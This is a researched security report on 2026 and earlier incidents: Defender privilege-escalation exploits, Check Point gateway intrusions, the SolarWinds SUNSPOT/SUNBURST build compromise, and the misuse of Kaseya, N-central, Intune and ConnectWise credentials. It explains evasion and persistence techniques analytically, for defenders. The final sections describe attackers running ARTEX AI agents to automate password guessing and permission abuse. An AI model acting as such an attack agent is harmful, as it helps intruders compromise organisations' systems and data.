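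From April 2026 a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse, or Chaotic Eclipse, published a series of working exploits for Defender and other parts of Windows, in protest at Microsoft's handling of his reports. Kovacs (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, identifies him as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany. Six of the Defender exploits have names:

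| Exploit | Published in 2026 | What it gave an ordinary user | Microsoft's fix | Observed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer | 3 April | SYSTEM | April | From 10 April |
| RedSun | 15 April | SYSTEM | May | From 16 April |
| UnDefend | 15 April | The ability to block Defender's detection updates | May | From 16 April |
| RoguePlanet | Around 10 June | SYSTEM | July, bypassed in August | Not known |
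| ShieldBreak | August, hours after that month's Windows updates | SYSTEM | None by 18 August | Not known |
| ShieldCrash | By 10 September | SYSTEM | None at publication | Not known |

BlueHammer combined a race condition with confusion over file paths. According to Xakep, a Russian security magazine, it gave an intruder access to the Windows database of local users' password hashes, and through it a way to gain SYSTEM privileges. RedSun exploited the way Defender restored certain files. HotHardware's *Rejected By Microsoft, 3 Defender Zero-Days Are Now Actively Exploited* quotes the researcher's explanation that Defender rewrote a malicious file to its original location if the file carried a cloud tag. The exploit used that write to attack system files. UnDefend gave no new privileges, but it left Defender running with outdated detection data. Like the scan crashes of August 2026, it reduced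 protection in a way that was easy to miss.

The security company Huntress saw attackers using BlueHammer a week after its publication, and RedSun and UnDefend one day after theirs, weeks before Microsoft fixed them. On the machine that Huntress examined, the intruders had already broken in and typed commands by hand to check their account's privileges before running the exploits to gain more. Harper's *Microsoft Scrambles To Patch ShieldBreak Zero-Day Flaw In Windows Defender* is therefore too reassuring when it describes exploits of this type as requiring direct access to the hardware. The attacker needs to run code on the machine, which can be done remotely.

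The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added RedSun and UnDefend to its list of flaws known to be under attack. Federal agencies had until 3 June to install the fixes or stop using Defender, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft confirms two major Defender security issues*.

RoguePlanet showed that a file-handling flaw can be hard to repair. It worked on Windows machines that had all of June's updates. By 18 June Microsoft was working on a patch (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft says it's hard at work on a patch*, 2026), and it released one in July, nearly a month after the disclosure (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Patches RoguePlanet Defender Flaw That Can Grant SYSTEM Privileges*, 2026). In August Nightmare Eclipse published ShieldBreak and called it a full bypass of that patch.

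Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, tested ShieldBreak and confirmed that it worked on the latest Windows 11. According to his account, reported in TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns*, it operated quite differently from RoguePlanet. RoguePlanet used a race condition to make Defender's quarantine process overwrite system files, while ShieldBreak changed a file's contents as Defender scanned it on arrival from cloud storage. Both gave an ordinary user SYSTEM privileges by changing files while Defender was handling them. Fixing one such flaw left another, and a lasting repair would probably have to limit what the privileged service does with any file that a user can still alter.

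Nightmare Eclipse also claimed that the July update's extra hardening could leak eight bytes of data, and described a way to make Defender fill a disk. TechSpot's *Microsoft's patch for a Windows Defender 0-day* took this to mean that the patch was apparently making things worse. That seems overstated because, by the researcher's own account, the bytes leaked only to drivers and filling the disk required a specially built server. The original flaw gave an intruder full control of the machine.

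ShieldCrash followed in September and gave full SYSTEM privileges on machines with that month's patches (Arghire, 2026, *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*). By 22 September the researcher had released another Defender exploit. Much of this series exists because one determined person chose to target Defender, so it is poor evidence that Defender has more flaws than competing products. In an earlier part of their research, p0w1_ found a flaw that let an ordinary user permanently stop most vendors' endpoint security sensors on Windows.

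### Check Point's gateways and management servers

Security gateways stand between an organisation's network and the internet. They include firewalls and often a login page for remote staff, so anyone on the internet may be able to send them input. During 2026, attackers repeatedly exploited gateways from Check Point, an Israeli security company. In June the company disclosed a flaw in certificate checking that let an intruder open a remote-access connection without a valid password. Check Point's *Security Advisory* reported that a few dozen organisations had been targeted.

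A more destructive campaign began on 30 October. Check Point Research, the company's own research team, investigated it, and IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) describes the team's report in detail. The intruders entered Israeli organisations' gateways through the staff login portal. They appear to have used PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language the portal uses. These flaws gave them only the portal's limited rights, so they then used a flaw in the gateway's command interface to gain access to root, the Linux account with almost complete control.

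With root access, the intruders installed a backdoor written for Check Point devices. It could steal the gateway's configuration, survive through backups and alter the firewall's logs, so investigators could no longer trust the device's record of the attack. The intruders then moved to a server that ran virtual machines and used a wiper, which overwrote files with zeros before deleting them. A second wave of attacks on 2 November hit organisations in several countries, with no sign of destruction. Attackers used the command-interface flaw against several dozen customers, according to 24-ore's *Hakerët shfrytëzojnë dobësitë PHP2Shell në pajisjet Check Point*, which relays Check Point's findings.

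Check Point did not determine who was responsible. The tools overlapped with a kit linked to a Chinese espionage group, but the wiper and its political message did not fit that group's known motives.

The intruders got in through flaws in PHP, a general web technology that Check Point had not written. A week earlier, other intruders had used the same flaws against firewalls from Palo Alto Networks, a competitor. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reports that these intruders found about 19,000 of the firewalls through a search engine for internet-connected devices, narrowed the list to 240 targets and compromised 24 of them in two days. Security appliances contain a lot of ordinary software, and their position in the network makes flaws in that software more valuable to attackers.

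Attackers can do more from the management server, which sets the rules that an organisation's firewalls enforce. In July 2026 Check Point released fixes for a flaw that let someone without a password obtain a login token and sign in with full administrator rights. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Check Point flaw to take over firewall management (CVE-2026-16232)* (2026) reported that a "handful" of customers had already been attacked. Remote attackers could use the flaw only if the server was reachable from the internet and accepted administrators' connections from any address. In September the company fixed another management-server flaw, which attackers had been exploiting since at least 23 July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers hit Check Point Management Servers and Spark firewalls* (2026).

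Attackers were still using the July flaw in the autumn. Cyber Security 360's *Check Point sotto attacco* describes how GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet attacks, watched one group operate on 24 Check Point management servers at 22 organisations between 17 October and 2 November. The group stole credentials, firewall databases and files from internal certificate authorities. In some cases it disabled the firewalls' protection by removing the security policies, according to TecnoAndroid's *Check Point, 24 server violati in 17 Paesi dalla campagna GT13*. GreyNoise saw the group use the flaw but could not establish how it first got in. Check Point told TecnoAndroid that the attackers had exploited the flaw.

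The fix had been available for almost three months by then. The gateway intrusions of 30 October also hit unpatched devices, about a week after Check Point had released a fix for the portal. Defender's engine fixes install automatically within days, but many organisations schedule firewall updates by hand because a failed update can cut off the whole network. This caution protects them from a bad update like CrowdStrike's but leaves known flaws open for longer.

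### Whether antivirus does more harm than good

While Defender exploits remained unpatched, some journalists listed switching Defender off as a possible workaround, as HotHardware did in April. In August, Harper relayed the same option from Malwarebytes, a competing vendor, along with a recommendation for its paid product and a warning that anyone who disabled Defender would need a replacement. If antivirus software adds more risk than it removes, however, a user should run none at all instead of replacing Defender.

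These flaws partly support that argument. An attacker can use a parsing flaw in the scanner to compromise a computer even if its user never opens a suspicious file, and installing the scanner adds vulnerable code to computers that would otherwise not have it. CVE-2021-1647 shows that attackers can find such flaws before defenders do.

But the five exploits of 2026 that granted SYSTEM help only someone who is already running code on the machine, and the scanner's main job is to stop unwanted code. Without a scanner, an ordinary malicious attachment could run without a rare exploit. Intruders' use of UnDefend is also evidence that Defender gets in their way, since they would have no reason to use it if they could ignore Defender. Removing Defender would not have ended the series either, because only five of the ten exploits that TechRadar lists up to mid-August attacked it. The other five attacked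 other parts of Windows, including its disk encryption. A replacement scanner would also have to parse hostile files with high privileges.

None of this measures how many attacks scanners prevent. A vendor's count of blocked files wouldn't measure that either, because it includes malware that would have failed anyway or that another defence would have caught. A better test would compare infections on similar machines with and without a scanner. Until good data of that kind exists, the claim that antivirus does more harm than good is unproven, and it is probably wrong for a typical Windows PC.

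An unsandboxed antivirus engine may add more risk than it removes on a server that accepts files from strangers, especially if the server only stores the files and never runs them. In 2017, an attacker could reach Microsoft's engine through the company's mail and web server software without logging in. The operator of such a server could instead scan files on a separate machine that holds no valuable data or credentials.

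## How malicious code entered SolarWinds Orion's signed updates

The group behind the SolarWinds compromise altered Orion before SolarWinds signed it, so customers installed the malicious code themselves as a routine update. The group did not need a flaw in software that customers were already running, unlike the attackers who broke into Check Point's gateways and those who later exploited management products from Kaseya and ConnectWise. In April 2021 the US government identified the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Security researchers usually call it APT29, the name used in MITRE's *SUNSPOT* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods.

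### What customers gave Orion

Orion monitors an organisation's routers, servers and applications and alerts staff when one stops responding. Like other network monitors, it held administrator credentials for many of these systems. It also needed a network path to nearly all of them, so customers let its traffic through their internal firewalls. CISA's emergency orders of December 2020 indicate how broad this access was. The agency told federal bodies to treat every machine Orion monitored as compromised (Krebs on Security, 2020) and to replace every credential stored in the product.

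Some customers probably also exempted Orion from antivirus scanning. Krebs on Security found a support advisory in which SolarWinds warned that its products might not work properly unless customers excluded their file directories from antivirus scans. SolarWinds' own documentation confirms that it gave advice on exclusions, but not that exact wording. A post on the company's user forum, *Any updates files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning*, reproduces its article on exclusions as it stood on 20 April 2021. By then SolarWinds had replaced the instructions with a notice of internal review, which still gave the subject as files, directories and ports to exclude from antivirus protection. The January 2025 revision of SolarWinds' *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018) is milder, describing exclusions as unnecessary but permitted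 and suggesting that customers switch off active scanning during installation if an antivirus product blocks Orion's files.

The exemptions probably made little difference before December 2020, because antivirus vendors did not yet know about the malicious file. Microsoft released its detections on 13 December, the day the compromise became public, and Defender began blocking the files three days later. From then on, a scanner that skipped an exempted folder could miss a file it would otherwise have recognised.

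### How the code got into a build

SolarWinds' investigation found that intruders were inside its network by 4 September 2019. Its chief executive later said they may have been exploring it since January that year. The company never established how they got in. In September they began inserting test code into Orion builds, and a version that SolarWinds released in October contained changes that did nothing harmful. If SolarWinds had noticed these changes, the intruders would have lost their access but kept their backdoor, which they had not yet used.

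Developers write and review a program such as Orion as source code, which a build server compiles into the files that customers install. The group placed a program now known as SUNSPOT on the build server. CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, analyzed the program in *SUNSPOT* and found a timestamp of 20 February 2020. SUNSPOT started whenever the server booted and checked every second for MSBuild, Microsoft's build tool. When it found MSBuild running, it read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether MSBuild was building Orion. If so, it backed up one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced it with a malicious version before the compiler read the file. After the build, it restored the original and deleted the backup.

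A failed build could have exposed the group, because SolarWinds' developers would have looked for the cause. SUNSPOT therefore swapped the file only if the original's hash matched the version the group had prepared for. It checked a second hash to confirm that the replacement had decrypted correctly. The malicious code also suppressed compiler warnings that developers might have noticed. The operators could safely stop SUNSPOT, because it would finish any swap in progress before exiting. CrowdStrike concluded that the group understood Orion's build process before it wrote the tool, and the trial the previous autumn would have helped it learn that process.

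The result was a normal Orion component with a hidden backdoor, which researchers named SUNBURST. SolarWinds signed one copy on 24 March 2020, according to *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the report in which the security company FireEye disclosed the attack. Customers could download the update from 26 March. SolarWinds released further affected versions until June, when the group removed SUNSPOT from the build machines.

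### How SUNBURST chose where to act

After installation, SUNBURST did nothing for 12 to 14 days. It then checked that it was running inside the genuine Orion program and that the computer belonged to a Windows domain, a centrally managed network. An analyst's isolated test machine often fails the domain check.

Next, SUNBURST looked for software that might expose it. CISA's *Malware Analysis Report* lists these programs, which include Microsoft Defender, CrowdStrike's Falcon and many other defensive products, along with debuggers and tools for recording network traffic. SUNBURST stored only hashes of the names, so researchers had to work out what each one stood for. FireEye explained that the malware waited and tried again later if it found a listed process or driver, but for certain services it changed a Windows setting so that they would not start again. Orion's services supplied the administrator-level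 rights needed for that change.

The same list contains network names such as "swdev.local" and "lab.brno". SolarWinds has a development office in the Czech city of Brno, so these were probably its own test networks, where the backdoor was meant to stay inactive. If so, SolarWinds could have run the finished product in its labs for months without seeing any malicious behaviour.

On other networks, SUNBURST looked up an internet address under the domain avsvmcloud.com. The request contained an encoded form of the victim's network name, so the group could see which organisation it had reached. Some replies made the backdoor shut down permanently, and others directed it to a second server, from which the group could read files, run programs or restart the machine. In December 2020 FireEye, Microsoft and the domain's registrar used the shutdown reply to disable copies of SUNBURST that were still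 active.

At the organisations it chose, the group soon stopped relying on Orion. FireEye found that it preferred to use stolen credentials and removed its backdoors once it had legitimate remote access. According to Microsoft's analysis, quoted by Krebs on Security, the group could forge the sign-on tokens that let employees reach many services through a single login, and so pose as any user. It could also add its own credentials to applications that already had permission to use an organisation's data. Neither disconnecting the Orion server nor the shutdown reply removed this access.

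### Eighteen thousand recipients and about a hundred targets

SolarWinds had about 300,000 customers. Some 18,000 were running affected versions of Orion, according to the Center for Internet Security's *The SolarWinds Cyber-Attack*, which cites the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (17 February 2021), Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said that roughly 18,000 organisations had downloaded the malicious update and that the group had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. If all of these agencies and companies had downloaded the update, the group pursued about 0.6% of the organisations it could have entered.

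Neuberger counted only known compromises and warned that investigators might find more, partly because many of the companies were technology suppliers whose products could be used to reach other victims. SolarWinds' later estimate was lower, at fewer than 100 customers hacked through SUNBURST. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, since the group also used routes other than Orion.

Of the 18,000 organisations that received the malicious update, the group spied on roughly one in 160. The others still had to search their networks and often rebuild servers, and most could not be sure at first whether the group had chosen them. The full 18,000 is the better guide to what an attacker with other aims could have done, because a group that wanted to destroy data would have had little reason to be selective. Neuberger said that the compromise raised concern because it could have become disruptive.

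### Why each safeguard let it through

When a vendor signs a program, it computes a hash of the finished file and signs the hash with a private key. Windows can then use the vendor's certificate to confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. This check can't detect tampering that happened before the file was signed. CISA found that the malicious component had a valid signature. The attackers didn't need to forge a signature or steal the key, because SolarWinds' normal release process signed the file. A signature on an AI model would likewise fail to reveal tampering that happened before the model was signed.

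The certificate was also hard to revoke because SolarWinds had used it to sign clean software. Revoking it at once would have cast doubt on products that customers still needed. According to SolarWinds' *FAQ*, the company revoked it on 8 March 2021, almost three months after the disclosure.

Reviewing the source code would not have exposed the malicious code either, because SUNSPOT left the stored code unchanged. A developer who later opened InventoryManager.cs would have seen the team's own code.

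Prompt updating, which is normally good practice, put customers at risk. An organisation that ignored Orion updates between March and December 2020 never received SUNBURST, and CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* treated older versions differently from the affected ones. But in the same guidance, CISA told agencies to update every Orion server still connected to a federal network by 31 December, because the product had so many other vulnerabilities. Attackers had already used one of them to install separate malware called SUPERNOVA. A customer would have had to hold back every update for more than eight months to avoid SUNBURST. A staged rollout would not have helped, because the first machines to receive the update would have appeared to work normally throughout.

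Orion's normal behaviour helped hide the malicious traffic. A monitoring server is supposed to contact large numbers of devices, and Orion also reported to SolarWinds through the Orion Improvement Program. SUNBURST disguised its messages as Improvement Program traffic and stored the information it collected in Orion's configuration files. FireEye found that the attackers mostly connected from internet addresses in the victim's country and gave their servers names copied from the victim's network.

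An ordinary firewall rule protected some customers. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in June 2021 that some organisations' firewalls had blocked the Orion server's outgoing connections, and that it had seen no further intrusion there. SUNBURST needed to reach the internet to receive commands. Such a rule takes effort to maintain, because administrators must decide which outside addresses each server needs, but it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the malware.

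### How FireEye found it

FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating the theft of the hacking tools it used to test customers' defences. Its staff first noticed that someone had registered a second phone for login checks on an employee's account, and the employee said it wasn't theirs. Investigators traced the intruders to the Orion server, then decompiled the Orion software into readable code.

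FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, 262 days after customers could first download the update and about 15 months after the intruders entered SolarWinds. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had already noticed unusual traffic from a trial Orion server in May 2020. The department brought in outside investigators and contacted SolarWinds, but none of them identified the altered update. Intelligence agencies were poorly placed to help because they could see little of private networks and, as Neuberger explained, the group launched its attack from inside the United States.

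CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update and the SolarWinds compromise both reached customers through a delivery channel they had good reason to trust. CrowdStrike's error was accidental, and the resulting crashes revealed it almost at once. The SolarWinds attackers hid their code and did extra work to keep Orion running normally. Crash reports and staged rollouts therefore protect well against errors like CrowdStrike's but offer almost no protection against the SUNBURST backdoor. Vendors need a way to check what an update contains as well as whether it crashes machines.

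### What the government changed

CISA's first step was *ED 21-01*, an emergency directive issued on the day of FireEye's disclosure. It required agencies to block traffic to and from machines where Orion had been installed, remove the attackers' accounts and wait for guidance before rebuilding. Agencies thus lost Orion's monitoring just when they needed to watch their networks closely. The nine compromised agencies then needed an independent review to confirm that the intruders had gone. Most had finished by 12 March 2021, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021), and the administration used the experience to standardise how agencies respond to incidents.

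In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required the government to set security standards for the software it buys, including rules for protecting build systems. Suppliers later had to attest that they followed secure development practices. An attestation is weak protection against an attack like this one, because SolarWinds' managers could have signed it in good faith while SUNSPOT was running. The White House budget office withdrew the government-wide attestation requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to individual agencies.

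The order also required civilian agencies to deploy endpoint detection and response software. The reasoning, which Neuberger had given in February, was that nobody can defend a network they can't see. This is sound, and such software might have revealed what the intruders did after they left the Orion server. But the government was responding to the compromise of one highly privileged product partly by installing more highly privileged products.

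### What parallel and reproducible builds can catch

SolarWinds redesigned its build process to address the weakness that SUNSPOT exploited. It now compiles the same source code in separate environments, with different staff credentials for each, and compares the results before release. If malware changes the source file in only one environment, the program built there won't match the others. An intruder would have to make the same change in every environment to escape notice.

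The comparison works best with reproducible builds, in which the same source code, tools and instructions always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Most software does not compile this way by default. Compilers may record the time of the build, the name of a folder or a random identifier, and any of these makes two untampered builds differ. Developers have to remove or account for this variation before a mismatch becomes a useful warning. Someone outside the company can then repeat the build and compare hashes without trusting the vendor's server. Anyone can do this for open-source software, but Orion's source code is private, so customers depend on SolarWinds or an auditor it gives access to the code.

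A reproducible build shows that a program matches its source code, but not that the source code is safe. If an intruder or a dishonest employee adds malicious code to the shared source, every environment will compile it and the builds will still match. Similarly, in 2024 developers discovered that a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool, had hidden a backdoor in its official release archives. Anyone who rebuilt the program from those archives could have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing builds also won't reveal a tampered compiler if every environment uses the same copy, or an honest mistake in the source, such as the bounds check missing from CrowdStrike's sensor.

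Even so, the technique would probably have caught SUNSPOT, unless the group had also broken into the second environment. It checks the step between the reviewed code and the signed file, which neither signing nor source review covered.

### How the SEC's case ended

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of misleading investors about the company's security before the attack and about how serious the attack was afterwards. The SEC had rarely pursued a security chief personally over a breach at his own company.

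In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case. He rejected the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after the attack, and the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity breached the rules on internal accounting controls. He let the agency continue with fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website. Internal documents appeared to contradict what the statement said about password and access controls. The SEC permanently dropped those claims on 20 November 2025, without a penalty, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

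So no court decided whether SolarWinds had misled anyone about its security, or whether better controls would have kept the group out. Some of the organisations the group broke into fared worse with the SEC than SolarWinds did. In October 2024 four technology companies, including Check Point, agreed to pay penalties of between $990,000 and $4 million each to settle charges that they had played down the breaches of their systems, without admitting wrongdoing.

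## How attackers misuse management consoles and delegated credentials

The SolarWinds attackers had to get a malicious file into Orion before they could reach any customer. An attacker who takes over a management console, or steals a credential that customers have already approved, may not need a malicious file, because the software carries out commands from anyone with the right login.

Sensors give limited protection when attackers misuse a management console. A wipe command from Intune, for example, arrives through the normal Microsoft channel with an administrator's authority. A sensor that blocked such commands would also stop the organisation from erasing a stolen laptop. An attack differs from routine administration in who issued the command and why, and the receiving machine has little information about either.

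### From one management product to 1,500 businesses

Many small businesses pay an outside firm, called a managed service provider, to run their computers. The provider often uses one management product for all its clients. On 2 July 2021 the ransomware group REvil exploited flaws in one of these products, Kaseya VSA, to get past the login on servers that Kaseya's customers ran themselves. It then used VSA to send a fake Kaseya update to the machines those servers managed. The update switched off several of Microsoft Defender's protections and encrypted the machines' files.

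In this case, the victims' own management software delivered the malicious code and ran it with high privileges. Kaseya had also told customers to exempt VSA's working folders from antivirus scanning, so some sensors would not have checked the files on arrival. According to Huntress' *Recap*, three service providers contacted Huntress within half an hour of each other to report that ransomware had hit them and their customers. As more reports came in, Huntress found that the only thing the victims had in common was VSA running on a local server.

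Kaseya said the attackers had directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers, many of them service providers, and had reached fewer than 1,500 businesses through them. If both totals were at those limits, each compromised customer exposed an average of 25 businesses. Heinemeyer (2021), in *Minimizing the REvil Impact Delivered via Kaseya Servers*, writes of "1,500+ companies", although Kaseya gave 1,500 as an upper limit. The number of encrypted machines is less certain. REvil's claim of more than a million is hard to believe, because it implies an average of almost 700 per business and the victims included dentists' and accountants' offices.

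Some victims had no dealings with Kaseya. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its shops because a supplier of its checkout systems used VSA. Coop's staff could not have patched the server the attackers used, and may not have known their checkouts depended on it.

Attackers used the same route in the summer of 2026 against N-able's N-central, another product popular with service providers. They bypassed the login, took over an administrator account and used N-central's remote-control feature to connect to managed machines. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit N-able N-central flaw to reach managed endpoints (CVE-2026-18577)* (2026), N-able had already fixed the flaw once but found a second way to exploit it. The company released another fix on 2 August. A day later, Huntress found that 55.6% of the N-central cloud servers it could reach among its partners and customers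 still lacked the new fix.

*N-able Says Attackers Take Over N-central Servers After Initial Fix Proves Incomplete* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Huntress saw the attackers use one service provider's server to enter nine organisations. They connected to only one machine in each, which suggests that they were preparing for later attacks. In November, a researcher published more than 30 further N-central flaws before N-able had fixed them, and attackers soon began to exploit some. *Hackers Target N-central Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that N-able patched those that attackers could exploit without logging in.

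### How the Stryker attackers used Intune

Unlike REvil, the attackers who hit Stryker in March 2026 apparently needed neither a software flaw nor ransomware. Stryker makes surgical and neurotechnology equipment and employs over 53,000 people, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran linked wiper attack* (2026). On 11 March, employees in several countries found that the attackers had erased their devices overnight.

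The most detailed account, summarised by the security company SOCRadar, comes from an anonymous source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. The source said the attackers compromised an administrator's account and created a new one with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in a Microsoft 365 tenant. They then used Intune's wipe command to erase nearly 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC.

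The second step gave the attackers a login of their own, which would still work if Stryker noticed the first intrusion and changed the compromised administrator's password. They already had a highly privileged account, since only such an account can appoint a Global Administrator, but it isn't clear how they got it. SOCRadar notes that Palo Alto Networks had linked the same group's recent operations to phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their credentials.

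Stryker has not publicly confirmed this sequence of steps. It said a cyberattack had disrupted its Microsoft environment worldwide. Guardz's *The Stryker Story* reports that the company also said it had no evidence of ransomware or malware. Both statements are consistent with the source's account.

Handala, a group with links to Iran, claimed responsibility. According to *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026), the group said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, shut offices in 79 countries and stolen 50 terabytes of data. Some later articles repeat the 200,000 figure as fact. The source's lower figure is more credible, though it rests on one unnamed person. It works out at one and a half devices per employee, roughly a laptop each and a phone for half the staff, whereas 200,000 would mean almost four. The attackers also had an obvious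 reason to exaggerate, and investigators found no sign of the claimed data theft.

The wipe also affected personal phones and computers that employees had enrolled for work, and some people lost personal data, according to a copy of BleepingComputer's report on the site Fixed Intel. Neita's *Stryker Incident Advisory* notes that the attack disrupted Stryker's orders, manufacturing and shipping, but that its connected medical devices kept working. Recovery from a mass wipe is likely to be harder than from the CrowdStrike outage, in which crashed PCs kept their files and staff could revive each PC by deleting one of them. A wiped device has to be set up again, normally through the same console that the attackers had controlled.

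Later that month CISA urged organisations to tighten access to their device-management systems. It recommended giving administrators only the rights they need, protecting their accounts with phishing-resistant authentication, and requiring a second administrator to approve sensitive actions such as wiping devices.

### How one application credential opened many tenants

Like Kaseya and N-able, ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly called SkyKick, copies clients' email, files and Teams chats from Microsoft 365. Huntress' *Never Just One Termite* explains that approving such an application creates an account for it inside the client's tenant and a record of its permissions.

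Cloud Backup was a multi-tenant application: a single application served all the clients and identified itself to Microsoft with the same credential in each tenant. When the application signs in, Microsoft checks the credential, looks up what that tenant's administrator has approved and issues an access token, which is a temporary pass. No employee takes part, so multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, gives no protection, as Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*. Anyone who steals the credential can enter each tenant as the backup service and get to the mailboxes and files that the service can reach. An AI agent with its own application identity in many tenants would create the same risk.

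CISA had already warned suppliers and customers about this in May 2025. Its *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) reported that attackers might have obtained the secrets of another Microsoft 365 backup service and used them to enter its customers' environments. The agency suspected a wider campaign against cloud applications with high permissions.

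In June 2026 attackers broke into Klue, a market-intelligence platform, with a credential left over from an abandoned prototype. They then altered the platform's code to collect the tokens that connected Klue to customers' Salesforce accounts and other services. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that the attackers stole business contacts and price quotes from Huntress, the security company that later investigated the ConnectWise attack.

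On 15 October 2026, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, someone signed in to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants as ConnectWise's backup application. The sign-ins came from a commercial hosting company, while the genuine service normally connected from Microsoft's cloud. They were a few seconds apart and followed a fixed order. Huntress took this as a sign that a script was working through a list, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026).

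### What Microsoft and Huntress counted

News reports often mix these sign-ins with an attempt to guess employees' passwords, which failed completely. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* keeps them apart, as does Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Microsoft and Huntress counted different things:

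| Activity | Microsoft | Huntress |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing employees' passwords | 327 accounts at eight organisations, with more than 151,000 failures and no success | Four law firms, with no success |
| Trying to sign in to tenants | More than 2,250 tenants, with ConnectWise application credentials | Almost 1,000 tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address |
| Succeeding | No total published with its report | 162 tenants confirmed by 16 October, and later more than 300 successes |
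| Changing privileges or credentials inside a tenant | "Multiple" customer environments | Two tenants |

Microsoft's own wording contributed to the confusion. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* shows that Microsoft's report gives 2,900 per minute both as the rate of attempts against more than 2,250 tenants and as the peak rate of failed password guesses. At that speed, one attempt on each tenant would have taken less than a minute. Tom's Hardware gives a much slower example of the application sign-ins, with just over 200 in under four minutes. The 2,900 figure therefore probably refers only to the password guessing. Business Today's *AI Powered hackers, 2,900 attempts a minute* presents the failed guesses as part of the attack through ConnectWise's applications.

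The true number of compromised tenants is somewhere in the wide range between Huntress's confirmed cases and Microsoft's count of attempts. Huntress can see only the organisations it monitors. Microsoft runs the sign-in system and could probably produce a much better total, but that total wouldn't show how much data the attackers took. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone read or copied data.

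The other large gap is how the credential was stolen. On 20 October, ConnectWise was still trying to find out how the intruders had first got in, and Tom's Hardware listed the method as unknown after Microsoft had published its findings. Without that explanation, other suppliers can't tell which of their own weaknesses to fix.

### What ARTEX changed

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise agreed but relied partly on Microsoft's intelligence, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately comment, and CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* notes that Beijing regularly denies involvement in hacking.

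The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which specialists look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems by attacking them with its permission. ARTEX runs several AI agents and can work with any AI model. According to Microsoft, ARTEX sped up the group's scanning, password guessing and abuse of application permissions. The agents could work around the clock and try several routes at once. In several intrusions, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

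Speed like this gives defenders less time to notice and respond, but it is hard to say how much it mattered at ConnectWise. The sweep that Huntress recorded on 15 October lasted 2 hours and 21 minutes, and ConnectWise did not disable the affected application identities until 07:00 UTC on 17 October, almost two days after the sweep ended. An attacker ten times slower would still have finished before then. An ordinary script can also work through a list of tenants without AI. The agents may have contributed more to choosing targets and deciding what to do after signing in, but the published figures don't separate their work from that of simpler automation.

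Customers, not ARTEX, gave the backup application access to their tenants when they approved it, in some cases probably years earlier. The group still had to break into ConnectWise before it could use that access, and ARTEX may have helped with the break-in. But the password guessing, which did not use the application's access, failed every time. Huntress also saw attempts on 16 tenants belonging to organisations in fields such as national security and trade. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* explains that these attempts failed because most of the organisations did not use ConnectWise, so the application had no account in their tenants.

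### Why revoking the credential was not enough

ConnectWise revoked the certificates behind the affected connections and disabled seven application identities, which stopped anyone from starting a new session as those applications. However, ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) warned that tokens Microsoft had already issued might keep working until they expired, and that these steps would not reverse changes the attackers had already made inside customers' tenants.

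Huntress found such changes in two tenants. In one, a ConnectWise application for managing Microsoft Teams gave itself the Global Administrator role. Within about five minutes, it had added credentials valid until 2028 to two other applications, one belonging to a product for service providers and the other to Huntress. An attacker who held those credentials could have returned as either application without using anything that ConnectWise controlled. Huntress says it has since removed the rogue credential. In the other tenant, the attackers followed the same procedure but planted the new secret elsewhere, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*.

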